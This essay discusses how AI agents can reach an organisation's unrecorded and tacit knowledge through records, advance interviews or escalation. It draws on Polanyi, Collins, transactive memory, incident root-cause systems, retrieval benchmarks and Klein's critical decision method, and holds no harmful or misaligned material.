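# Giving AI agents access to what an organisation's staff know but have not written down

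## What an organisation knows without writing it down

Every organisation depends on things its staff know but have never written down, such as how to judge an unusual case, why a rule or a setting exists, and whom to ask about a difficult customer. People mostly pass this knowledge on by working together. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that when experienced employees leave or change roles, an organisation may lose documents and procedures, as well as the judgment to recognise exceptions, handle relationships and adapt routines to a particular situation.

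Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to run a search, query a database or message a person. An agent can go through an organisation's records far faster than any employee. Records here means whatever work leaves behind in writing or data, such as tickets, chat, call transcripts, code history and documents. The agent can't search what people know but never recorded in the same way, and some of its tasks will go wrong without that knowledge.

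### An invented example

In an invented example, a company's payment system tries to collect a payment, tries once more if that fails, and then stops. It used to make more attempts, but an engineer lowered the limit to two after a partner bank froze the accounts of customers whose payments had failed three times. The ticket for the change reads only "lower retry limit", and the engineer has since moved to another team.

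A year later, a manager asks an AI agent to reduce the number of failed payments. The agent finds the limit in the code, finds the ticket, and works out that many of the failed payments would probably succeed on a third try. Raising the limit looks like an easy improvement, and the agent has read nothing that suggests otherwise, but the change would freeze accounts again.

The agent lacks know-why, in this case the reason for the limit. Software engineers call this design rationale, meaning the reasons for a decision, including the options rejected and the constraints at the time. The agent also lacks know-who, in this case that one particular engineer dealt with the bank and now works in another team. And it lacks that engineer's know-how, the skill of recognising from a handful of odd complaints that the bank was freezing the accounts, and of getting the bank to release them.

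These labels come from a list that Lundvall and Johnson proposed in 1994. *Other knowledge typologies* summarises the list, which also includes know-what, meaning facts. It describes know-why as knowledge of causes, which spares people trial and error and matters most in science-based fields. Inside a company, the missing "why" is more often somebody's reason for a decision. A language model learns a lot about causes from its training and can explain why banks in general dislike repeated payment attempts, but it can't infer from that what this bank did to these customers.

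### Knowing more than one can tell

Writers on the subject usually call all of this "tacit knowledge", a term from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist, for example, knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and may even ride well with an entirely wrong theory of balance.

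Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we attend to a whole, such as staying on a bicycle, we rely on many particulars, such as small muscle movements. We know the particulars only through what they contribute to the whole. If we turn our full attention to them, the performance breaks down, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

He thought the same held for intellectual skills, which are closer to office work. Any description of a face fits millions of people, yet we recognise an acquaintance at a glance. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold, Fuchs hesitated, and he recognised Gold only from a film of him walking about. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students have to learn to apply the list by practising at the bedside under a teacher. A fraud examiner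 has this kind of knowledge when they find a claim suspicious before they can say what is wrong with it.

Polanyi thought such knowledge could be partly put into words. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, which helps in training, and a person who switches attention to the particulars can describe some of them. The description is always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover the knack of putting the pieces together. So tacit knowledge, in the strict sense, is knowledge that a person uses but cannot *fully* put into words. Knowledge elicitation is a family of structured methods for helping experts put as much of it into words as they can.

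### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins thought the term "tacit knowledge" had come to cover several different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorts such knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from stating it.

- Relational tacit knowledge is what somebody could describe if they made the effort. In a later reply to reviewers, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret. Or the person who knows may not realise what the other person needs, so that it never occurs to them to mention it, a situation for which Collins has the name "mismatched saliences".
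- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, like balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. The rules of a language are the standard case, and so is knowing how to ride that bicycle in traffic. As Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains in a review of the book, Collins locates this knowledge in the society and sees the individual as a sort of parasite on it.

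Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge. He sees no way to spell out collective knowledge by small steps from what we know now, though he allows that some genius may find one tomorrow.

The kinds mostly occur together in one piece of work, which makes them easy to confuse. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but the judgment of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on the people who eat it. In the payment case, the reason for the limit is relational, because the engineer could explain it in one sentence. How hard one may press a partner bank for a favour, and how much inconvenience customers will tolerate, are closer to the collective kind. The somatic kind matters less in an office than in a factory or an operating theatre.

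### Tacit, or only unrecorded

By this standard, much of what people call tacit knowledge in organisations is only unrecorded, meaning that someone could state it but nobody has written it down where the agent can find it. Recent work on AI in companies often fails to distinguish tacit knowledge from unrecorded knowledge. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for a company-wide AI system, places tacit knowledge in Slack threads, WhatsApp voice notes, recorded calls and the margins of proposals. A remark in a recorded call is already in the records, so the difficulty is finding and understanding it.

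Sundaresan (2026) is more careful in *Hivemind*, a design for letting employees' AI assistants exchange what they have learned. He first uses "tacit" loosely, to include the rationale behind technical decisions, the memory of past failures, and a team's habits and rules of thumb, but later narrows the claim. He says that an AI system's memory holds only the traces of knowledge that surface while people work with the system, and that it can begin to approximate only the relational kind of Collins's three. This is a large concession in theory, but it may matter less in practice, because people can usually state the reasons for decisions and what they remember of failures.

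The confusion is understandable. Collins points out that relational knowledge looks and feels just like the other kinds until somebody states it, because the only way to get it is to deal with the person who has it. His first published paper, from 1974, was about scientists learning to build a new type of laser, which he described at the time as something like learning a language. He now thinks that much of what they had to get from each other was relational, and that all his earlier writing failed to distinguish the three kinds.

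The software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes tacit context, which nobody has documented and people often do not consciously articulate, from implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information. Suppose the bank's notices about frozen accounts are still in a shared mailbox, and each is dated a few minutes after a third payment attempt. No document gives the reason for the limit, but the mailbox and the payment log together imply it. This is a hidden fact, meaning one that an answer depends on but that only other data reveals. An agent could work it out if it had access to both sources and thought to compare them, but Shaw warns that the chain of reasoning may be too long for this to happen.

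### Transactive memory

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed a theory of know-who. He had couples in mind, and suggested that people who are close to each other remember things as a system, which he called transactive memory. For example, a partner who doesn't know where the candles are can still find them in a blackout by asking the other.

Members specialise, so that each is responsible for remembering certain things, and each keeps a rough directory of what the others know. New information goes to the member whose area it belongs to, and anyone who needs it later asks that member. *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) calls these processes directory updating, information allocation and retrieval coordination. The comparison with computers is fairly exact, because machines with separate memories can share them if each one stores a short,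 up-to-date record of what the others contain.

*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes how people fill in their directories of who knows what. With a stranger, they begin from stereotypes about age or sex. After that they rely on agreed responsibilities (whoever takes on the bills becomes the source for anything financial) and on impressions of who is more expert. They also notice who had access to a piece of information, especially who heard it first, spent longest with it or dealt with it most recently. The payment engineer's old colleagues probably know whom to ask because they remember who spent that week on the phone to the bank.

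Researchers have since extended the idea from couples to work teams, including software developers, anaesthetists and air traffic controllers, and have mostly found that teams with such a system perform better. Many define such a system as a shared understanding of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, object that this leaves out the specialised knowledge itself and the processes by which members store and retrieve it. All three affect one another over time. Someone known for understanding banks, for example, is sent the questions about them, and so comes to understand them better.

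Their objection matters for anyone who wants to give an agent a directory of staff and their skills. The directory is useful only if the people in it hold different knowledge, keep receiving what belongs to their area, and answer when asked. It also has to be accurate. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* proposes judging a transactive memory system by how accurate members' beliefs about each other's expertise are, how far they share those beliefs, and how far they take part. Written directories tend to become inaccurate because, as Sundaresan observes, people stop updating them as workloads rise. In the payment case, though, an outdated list that still has the engineer under "payments" would lead to the right person, while one corrected after the engineer's move might not.

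### What a newcomer gets from being there

A new employee does not know the reason for the retry limit either, and might make the same mistake as the agent on the first day. But the employee stays, and over some months they overhear a complaint about the bank, see whom people go to when a payment goes wrong, and are stopped by a colleague when they propose something foolish. They build up a mental directory of who knows what without trying to. Colleagues also add the newcomer to their own directories, and start forwarding whatever concerns the newcomer's area.

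An agent typically starts a task with its instructions, its tools and whatever retrieval brings up. Retrieval finds stored passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. The agent may also remember earlier sessions, but those took place inside the software too. It seldom has a permanent entry in anyone's directory, so nobody thinks to tell it that the bank has changed its rules.

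Shaw says that such systems work from "digital shadows", the part of reality that happens to leave a trace in data. She recalls a visit to a chemical company that had just built a central control room, where staff could watch data from the whole plant. It gave them less control than they had expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems by noticing a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around the plant, which they couldn't do from the control room. An AI agent always has this limitation, because it works only from data.

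### Three routes

There are three ways for an agent to get at what it lacks.

1. Reading the records: the agent searches what past work has left behind and infers what it can.
2. Interviewing staff in advance: a person or an AI system draws out what employees know and stores it before any agent needs it.
3. Asking staff when the need arises: the agent stops in the middle of a task and puts a question or a decision to a person, which engineers call escalation.

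How well each method works depends on whether the knowledge is tacit or only unrecorded. Any of the three might recover the reason for the retry limit. Reading works if the frozen accounts left a trace somewhere other than the ticket. An interview works if the retry limit comes up, but mismatched saliences are a danger, since the engineer may not think a one-line change from last year is worth mentioning. Asking "why is the limit two?" would get the answer in a minute, provided the agent suspects there is a reason and can find the engineer.

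Better questions help only up to a point when knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the expert may give a partial account or, like the cyclist, a mistaken one. Song and colleagues make the related point that describing work is not the same as knowing how to perform it. This is a reason for caution about "agent skills", the packages of instructions and examples that companies now write to pass a worker's methods to an agent. An agent may instead be able to learn the pattern from records of many past cases, which show what the expert decided whether or not the expert can explain it. It can also ask the expert for a decision without an explanation, since a doctor who cannot say how she recognises a disease can still recognise it in the next patient.

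## The case for reading the records

People who want agents to learn from records argue that organisations have already written down much of what an agent needs. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, list policies, process diagrams, knowledge-base articles and data on past cases. They think the main difficulty is turning this material into a form agents can use.

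Reading records takes no extra staff time, because people already write tickets and messages as they work. Interviews do take time, and Sundaresan notes that employees are often too busy to put what they know into words. Records also date from close to the event. Engineers write an incident report, which describes a failure's timeline, causes and follow-up actions, while they are dealing with the failure or soon afterwards. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) point out in *CloudIR-Bench* that these reports contain engineers' observations and reasoning, which machine measurements often don't show.

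The reports are still there after the engineers have left, and software can search hundreds of thousands of them in less than a second, much faster than people can. Chen, Xie and colleagues say in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) that on-call engineers have so many troubleshooting guides that looking for the right one can prolong an outage. They also found that failures tend to repeat, and that in a year of incidents from Microsoft's email service, 93.8% of the recurring ones came back within 20 days.

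Operators of large computer systems have long relied on such records. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites Google's experience that a good playbook (written instructions for a known kind of failure) cuts the average repair time to about a third. It likens today's diagnosis agents to "a freshly hired on-call engineer for a single incident", because they start afresh with each alert. An agent that can read about earlier failures starts with some of what a longer-serving engineer would know.

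### How an agent uses past incidents

Suppose someone has raised the retry limit in the payment system after all, and customers are complaining that they can't use their accounts. An agent investigating this would typically go through five steps.

1. Before anything happens, software prepares an index of past tickets and incident reports. In the design of Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, one language model shortens each report and another turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
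2. When the new incident arrives, the software makes an embedding of its description and looks up the past incidents with the closest embeddings. This would bring up the first time the bank froze accounts, if somebody wrote a report on it.
3. The agent follows links from the old report to the chat between the people who handled the failure, and to code changes from around that time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, mentions a system called Orca that ties incidents to recent code changes so that engineers can rank and inspect the suspicious ones.
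4. The agent proposes a cause and checks it against current data, because the same symptom may have a different cause this time. Here it would check whether each account froze just after a third payment attempt.
5. It reports the cause together with the evidence, so that an engineer can check both.

The search in step 2 starts from a symptom. The agent in the original example, which a manager had asked to reduce failed payments, had no symptom to start from because no accounts had frozen yet. It would have had to look for old incidents involving the retry limit before changing it. Past incidents are therefore more directly useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one.

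### Finding the causes of cloud failures

Most of the evidence comes from cloud services, where the task is to find an incident's root cause, the fault behind the symptoms. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), an early large study by Microsoft researchers, covered more than 40,000 of the company's incidents. The researchers gave GPT-3 models extra training on past reports and asked the engineers responsible for the incidents to judge the results.

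A model given extra training doesn't reliably recall the details of what it was trained on, and it needs more training whenever the systems change. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 without further training and put similar past incidents into its prompt, chosen from 98,308 at an unnamed cloud provider. The causes it proposed scored 49.7% higher on measures of how closely they matched the engineers' own text than those it proposed without examples. The engineers responsible for the incidents rated its answers 43.5% higher for correctness than those of a specially trained model.

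Chen and colleagues built RCACopilot, which also uses past incidents but collects more evidence first. For each type of alert, experienced engineers set up a workflow that gathers logs and other data. A language model condenses the data to about 120 words. The system then finds five similar past incidents, each from a different category of cause, and asks GPT-4 which one most likely shares the new incident's cause, or whether the new incident is unlike anything seen before.

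Chen and colleagues tested it on 653 incidents from the email service, using three quarters as past incidents and the rest as the test. It scored 0.766 on micro-F1, a measure on which 1 means that every incident got the right category. GPT-4 with the same summaries but no past incidents scored 0.026. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the categories are the team's own labels, such as "HubPortExhaustion", and a model that has never seen them can hardly guess them. It scored only 0.533 on a second measure, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. About a quarter of the 653 incidents had a new kind of cause, so there was no earlier case to find.

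The formula that RCACopilot uses to rank past incidents also takes account of their age:

similarity = 1 / (1 + *d*) × e^(−0.3 *t*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two embeddings and *t* is the time between the two incidents. If *t* is in days, an incident from ten days ago gets about 5% of the weight it would get if it happened today, and one from a year ago gets almost none. This suits an email service whose failures repeat within weeks. In the payment company, the important incident happened a year earlier, so a search tuned this way would miss it even though the report still exists.

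Later studies report results from live operation. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes a 53-day trial at the computer maker Lenovo, in which a group of cooperating agents diagnosed 10,492 incidents with 84% accuracy. The agents were right about 97% of one group of incidents, taking about 30 seconds for each, but only 54% of the rest, which involved several components, unclear symptoms or incomplete evidence. The figures imply that about three in ten incidents were in this harder group. According to *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), Microsoft's diagnosis agents now fetch alerts, maps of the dependencies between services, and past incident records. When an agent fails, engineers often read through what it did, adjust its prompt and run it again by hand.

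*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that has supported several thousand incidents at Meta. Software condenses each reviewed incident into a "failure signature", which gives the context, the symptoms, the cause, how engineers stopped the harm, and the evidence that distinguishes this cause from others with similar symptoms. The team that owns each service adds its own diagnostic checks. During an incident, a lead agent forms several hypotheses and sends other agents to test them on live data. Afterwards, people compare the agents' investigation with the engineers' conclusions, and the service's owner must approve any change to the stored knowledge.

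Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Ghosh and colleagues scored, and a useful direction in 60%. Half of its first useful hypotheses came within seven minutes. When engineers had its help, the time from detecting a failure to stopping the harm was about 52% shorter. But the incidents were not randomly assigned, so the ones where engineers had its help may have been easier to resolve for other reasons.

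Ghosh and colleagues treat a past incident as a source of hypotheses, never as proof. In one class of recurring failures, the affected service and the recent changes differed each time, but engineers could reuse their method of investigation, including the tests that distinguished between causes. This is closer to know-how than to a list of past answers. But much of it came from service owners who wrote out their checks. RCACopilot also depends on workflows that engineers build, so neither system shows what an agent can do by only reading records.

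Tran and colleagues come closer to testing that. They collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed the causes, and asked language models to work them out from the title and a summary. Adding the five most similar past incidents to the prompt improved the results consistently but modestly. The models tended to suggest generic remedies. They had no tools to investigate with, and the scoring measured only how similar their answers were to the text of the published reports. Public reports may also be too vague to learn much from. One on delayed Gmail messages explains only that a configuration change had "adversely affected" how Gmail manages traffic.

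Some organisations have too few similar failures for this approach to work. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) deals with self-driving haulage trucks, where an incident leaves a single recording of one journey, and failures are too varied and rare to solve from past tickets. Past incidents seem to help most when a large service often fails in similar ways and its engineers describe the failures in detail.

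### Undocumented knowledge in Meta's code

Program code is also a record, and some of what it implies appears in no document. On its engineering blog, Meta (2026) reports that agents working on a data-processing system with more than 4,100 files often produced code that ran but was subtly wrong. The agents lacked information about the system, for example that two of its modes use different field names for the same operation, or that they must never delete certain values marked "deprecated", because older data still depends on them.

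Meta's engineers had more than 50 specialised agents go through every file. For each part of the code, an agent answered five questions:

1. What does this part configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns cause failures?
4. What does it depend on elsewhere?
5. What undocumented knowledge is buried in the comments?

The last question produced the most valuable material. Other agents condensed the answers into 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines each, and further agents checked them in several rounds. The guides document more than 50 patterns of the kind that had misled the agents.

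In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the guides needed about 40% fewer tool calls. Meta also says that guidance on complex work now takes about 30 minutes, instead of about two days of research and asking engineers. It doesn't report how much more often the code was correct, and six tasks is a very small sample. Meta also mentions academic research in which AI-written guides made agents less successful on well-known open-source projects. It argues that models already know those projects from training but have never seen Meta's private code.

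The agents read only files, so whatever they found must have been in the code or its comments, or followed from them, although Meta says this knowledge had previously existed only in engineers' heads. In the terms used earlier, these were hidden facts, or remarks that nobody had gathered in one place. Agents using the same method on the payment system would find the retry limit, but they would find the reason for it only if a comment gave or implied one. The guides also go out of date, so Meta has agents check them every few weeks. It warns that an outdated guide does more harm than having none.

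### Rules that people approve

The incident systems and Meta's guides used real organisations' records. Two other proposals, organisational memory and Hivemind, have so far been tested only on invented data.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues at the software company SAP want all of an organisation's agents to share one collection of rules, which they call an organisational memory. Software extracts the rules from documents and stores each one separately, with its source, the situations it applies to, the action it requires and its purpose. One example rule requires every purchase request to name a valid cost centre, so that the organisation can trace all spending to a responsible unit. A program compares each new rule with the existing ones to find duplicates and conflicts, and a human expert decides what goes in. When an agent starts a task, it sends a description of the situation and gets back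 a small set of rules that apply.

The agent in the payment example lacked a stored purpose. The software can fill one in only where a document gives the reason.

To test the idea, Kirchdorfer and colleagues wrote nine documents for an imaginary company, with 11 purchasing rules spread among them, and gave agents ten requests from employees. An agent had to create the purchase request correctly, or refuse if the request broke a rule. The researchers ran each request four times with two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

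| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| Ordinary retrieval of document passages | 70% | 80% |
| Organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

Ordinary retrieval failed mostly on rules that apply to everything. When an employee asked for notebooks, the search missed the rule about cost centres because the passage in the finance policy had little in common with the request. The organisational memory found it because the rule was stored as applying to all purchases. Most of the memory's remaining errors were refusals of acceptable requests, caused by a rule that the software had extracted too broadly.

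The test was small, with only ten requests and one invented process. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also left out the simplest alternative, giving the agent all nine documents, because they said this would be impossible in a large company. The test shows an advantage over ordinary retrieval, but no one has yet shown the same advantage in a real company with thousands of overlapping and contradictory documents.

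### Memory from everyday work with AI

Policies and reports leave out much of what people think about while working. Some of this now comes up in conversations with AI assistants, which may keep a memory of earlier sessions. Sundaresan's Hivemind would let one employee's assistant query another's. In his example, Alice has trouble connecting a login system. Her assistant queries Bob's, which recorded three months ago how Bob solved the same problem. Alice gets Bob's reasoning, with his name on it, without having to interrupt him.

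Each person's memory stays on their own system. Two employees first agree to connect and choose which topics to share. Their assistants then exchange topic names and synonyms for them once a day, since teams often have different names for the same thing. Questions and answers pass through a central server in encrypted form, which exposes who is in contact with whom but not what they exchange. If one assistant has nothing useful, it can refer the other to a third person's assistant. This gives the assistants a directory of who knows what, which the software keeps up to date.

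Sundaresan built a prototype that passed all nine checks he ran on it with three invented users. In one check, it answered a question about a "pharmaceutical compound registry" by finding the right notes under "drug-discovery" in the memory of one user, Bob. The checks show that the software works as he designed it, but he did not test it with real employees or measure any benefit.

The records in Hivemind take staff little extra effort, but they cover only what people happened to discuss with an assistant. If the payment engineer had asked an assistant to help change the retry limit and mentioned the bank, Alice could find out why the limit was changed. If the engineer had settled everything by phone and changed the number by hand, the records would contain nothing about it. After someone leaves the organisation, their records would remain readable for a limited period.

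### A test on an invented company

All of these methods depend on finding the right document among many. Companies rarely let outsiders test this on their internal documents, which are confidential, so Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) created an imaginary technology company, Redwood Inference, for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*. Its archive has about 512,000 documents. More than half are Slack threads, and the rest include emails, tickets, sales records, meeting transcripts, code reviews and wiki pages.

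Sun and colleagues began with a description of the company, its main initiatives, a list of employees and a folder structure, and had language models write the documents from these. For important projects, the model could read related documents as it wrote, so that the documents referred to the same people and decisions. They generated the rest with a cheaper process that gave the model less context. They then made the archive messier by moving 8% of the documents to the wrong folders, adding off-topic files, and making near-copies with certain facts changed.

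They wrote 500 questions of ten types and tried three ways of finding the documents: an ordinary keyword search, a search using embeddings like those in the incident systems, and an agent that looked through the files itself for up to ten minutes per question. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in all three cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question (number) | What it requires | Keywords | Embeddings | Agent |
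|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (175) | One document, with some of the same words | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Semantic (125) | One document, in different words | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Within one document (40) | Combining distant parts of a long text | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Project (40) | Combining documents from one project | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Constrained (30) | The one document that meets every condition | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
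| Conflicting (20) | Noticing that a newer document replaces an older one | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Completeness (20) | Finding every relevant document | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Miscellaneous (20) | Informal files in odd places | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| High-level (10) | An overview of the company | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Not found (20) | Recognising that the answer is missing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
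| All (500) | | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

Keyword search, the oldest of the three methods, did best overall. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models learn mostly from public text and so handle a company's code names and abbreviations badly. Searching also became harder as the archive grew, because more documents resembled the right one. All three methods did poorly when a question used different words from the document, which is likely to be common when an agent doesn't know what its colleagues call things.

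The results for superseded documents and missing answers are more encouraging, though each rests on only 20 questions. An agent that can tell the archive has no answer could ask a person. But these systems were given the questions, whereas the agent in the payment example had to come up with its own and never asked why the limit was two.

Sun and several colleagues work for Onyx, which sells software for searching company documents. Onyx's own product leads the *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) leaderboard with 72.4%, followed by OpenClaw with 68.2% and OpenAI's File Search with 61.0%, and the lowest score is 24.9%. The scoring is stricter than in the table because a correct answer gets credit only for the share of the required facts it includes.

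An invented archive may be easier or harder than a real one. Sun and colleagues say their chat threads stay on topic far more than real ones do, which means less irrelevant material to discard but also less realistic confusion. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 9,664 real documents from eight fields, such as law, finance and health. Its 362 questions required an agent to find figures in several files, reconcile different units and dates, and calculate a number. The best of eight models got 59.4% right. Guo and colleagues had removed any question that three of the models could all answer, which lowers the score, and stronger models have come out since. The documents also came from the public web, so they include no private company chat.

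Both tests measure how well a system finds and combines written information, so they cannot show how much of what staff know gets into the records. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has no category for questions about who is responsible for something or who understands it best. Sun and colleagues leave such questions for future work, partly because records refer to the same person in several ways, such as by full name, user name or job title, and are seldom mainly about that person.

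## The case for interviewing staff in advance

The strongest argument for interviews is that they can capture knowledge that nobody has recorded. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report on a commercial system that turns workers' experience into material for agents, gives the example of a maintenance expert who diagnoses a fault from an unusual sound, the recent repairs and the current load. The work order would probably mention only the repair. Staff discuss some rare but serious failures without ever writing them down, and the record of a successful fix may leave out the conditions that made it work.

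An interviewer can also ask about reasons and exceptions. If a ticket reads only "lower retry limit", the interviewer can ask the engineer who wrote it to explain. Because the interview happens before anyone needs the answer, colleagues have time to check it. The company keeps the written result after the engineer leaves.

Interviewing staff in advance also helps in cases like the payment example. If somebody has already asked staff the reason for a setting and recorded it alongside, the agent will see the reason without having to suspect that it exists.

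### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Long before language models, in the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of if-then rules taken largely from interviews with specialists. MYCIN, for example, was a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. Getting the rules from experts was harder and slower than writing the program that applied them.

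In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe knowledge of a particular field as very powerful but hard to collect. Interviewers have to collect it afresh for each field because the manuals are often inadequate. The best experts tend to be too busy to take part, and some dislike being interviewed. Organisations may send whoever has the highest rank instead of whoever is best at the work. Experts may also be unwilling to contradict each other in front of colleagues.

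Even a complete list of facts and rules may not amount to expertise, just as grammar and vocabulary don't amount to fluent speech. Experts matter most in rare cases that textbooks don't cover, and asking experts a general question about how they work is unlikely to bring those cases up. So the builders of a system had to test what they had collected, find the gaps and contradictions, and go back to the expert, often many times.

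Language models remove one part of the bottleneck because they can use an expert's answer in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate it into formal rules. The interviewer still has to find the right expert, get some of their time and ask questions that bring out knowledge beyond what is in the textbook.

### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a way of asking such questions while studying fire commanders for the US Army. They had noticed that experienced commanders rarely reported comparing options. A commander would recognise a familiar kind of situation and think first of the usual response. One commander, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered each piece of equipment in turn without comparing it with the others. He saw that a standard harness wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment, and then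 thought of a ladder belt, which he used.

Someone who works like this has little to say about how they choose between options, but may be able to say what they saw and when. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, a page on his website, describes the method as a set of questions about real, non-routine events that called for expert decisions. The interview goes roughly like this:

1. **Choose a hard case.** The interviewer asks for an event in which experience mattered, so that a less experienced person might have failed. Mistakes are useful too. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for events from the previous three months, but found that people remembered critical ones well even after a year or more.
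2. **Hear the story.** The expert tells it from start to finish with few interruptions, which gives an overview and makes them more willing to cooperate.
3. **Fix the timeline.** The two go through the event again and set down what happened when, and what the expert knew at each point. This clears up contradictions and often brings back details. Drawing a map helps.
4. **Probe changes of understanding.** What did the expert notice, what did they expect to happen next, and what made them see the situation differently?
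5. **Probe the decision points.** Where could they have done something else, and why didn't they?
6. **Ask what-if questions.** Later versions of the method add these. The interviewer may ask what a beginner would have done, or what the expert would have done if one fact had been different.

The best-known example is a 1993 study of neonatal intensive care nurses by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter. Experienced nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before laboratory tests confirmed it. When asked how they knew, they tended to credit intuition or experience. But when Crandall and Getchell-Reiter had them talk through the cases of particular babies they had cared for, the nurses named specific signs. Some did not appear in the medical literature, and some were the opposite of what doctors look for in adults.

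*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) applied similar methods to necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease of newborns, and again drew out knowledge missing from nursing texts. Part of what had looked like intuition was what Collins calls relational knowledge, which the nurses could state when asked in the right way.

Much of this evidence comes from people who worked with Klein, including Militello, who was on the staff of his company. Nurses may report a sign that turns out to be wrong when someone checks it against a larger number of babies. Klein and MacGregor say their analysis of decision points was "largely inferential", so part of the result is the interviewer's interpretation. Experts may also leave things out, even in a good interview.

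The method has also been used outside emergencies. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes its use with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, used a related technique, applied cognitive task analysis, with five senior software engineers. The engineers broke a task such as debugging into steps and picked out the ones that needed judgment. One recalled an endless loop in a web application that nobody noticed because the software suppressed the error messages.

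### Interviewing the payment engineer

The engineer might never mention the retry limit in a general interview about the payment system. They are more likely to mention it if asked about a difficult week, because people remember a week of phone calls with a bank better than a one-line change to a setting. The table shows how the rest of the interview might go.

| Step | Question | Possible answer |
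|---|---|---|
| Hard case | When did payments last go wrong in a way that the instructions didn't cover? | When customers suddenly couldn't use their accounts. |
| Timeline | What happened first, and what did you know then? | A few odd complaints came in. We thought it was a login problem. |
| Change of understanding | What made you suspect the bank? | All the customers used the same bank, and each account froze just after a third payment attempt. |
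| Decision point | What else could you have done besides lowering the limit for everyone? | We could have lowered it for that bank only, but this was quicker and we needed to stop the harm. |
| What-if | What would have to change before you would raise it again? | The bank would have to drop its rule, or we would need a separate limit for each bank. |

The interviewer could turn this into a three-sentence note, shown to anyone who opens the setting. It would say that the bank freezes accounts after a third failed attempt, that nobody should raise the limit without asking the bank first, and which engineer dealt with the incident. The last answer is especially useful to an agent trying to reduce failed payments. A separate limit for each bank would let the company make a third attempt at every other bank.

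But somebody would first have to decide that this engineer was worth interviewing. A large company has thousands of settings and past incidents, and most of them will never matter to an agent. Klein and MacGregor describe knowledge elicitation as costly and time-consuming, so a company can cover only a small part of what its staff know.

### When an AI conducts the interview

An AI interviewer would cost far less and could talk to every engineer at a time that suited them. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tried this with software professionals and students in Brazil. They customised ChatGPT to hold spoken interviews of 10 to 15 minutes. Half the participants talked about refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and the other half about using AI to plan and manage software projects. The interviewer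 asked one question at a time and asked for concrete examples. At the end, participants asked it for a structured summary and sent that to the researchers.

Of the 66 people whose submissions the researchers analysed, 60 rated the experience positively and 59 would do it again. But about 29% found the questions generic, the same share thought the interviewer took too little account of their answers, and 27% wanted more depth. When asked to compare the AI with a human interviewer, 38% leaned towards the human, 20% leaned towards the AI, and the rest chose the midpoint.

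Those weaknesses would seriously weaken a critical decision interview, which depends on follow-up questions about particular moments. Ten minutes is also very little time to go through an incident several times. But Gheyi and colleagues used a fixed list of topics, and a system designed to explore a single incident might do better.

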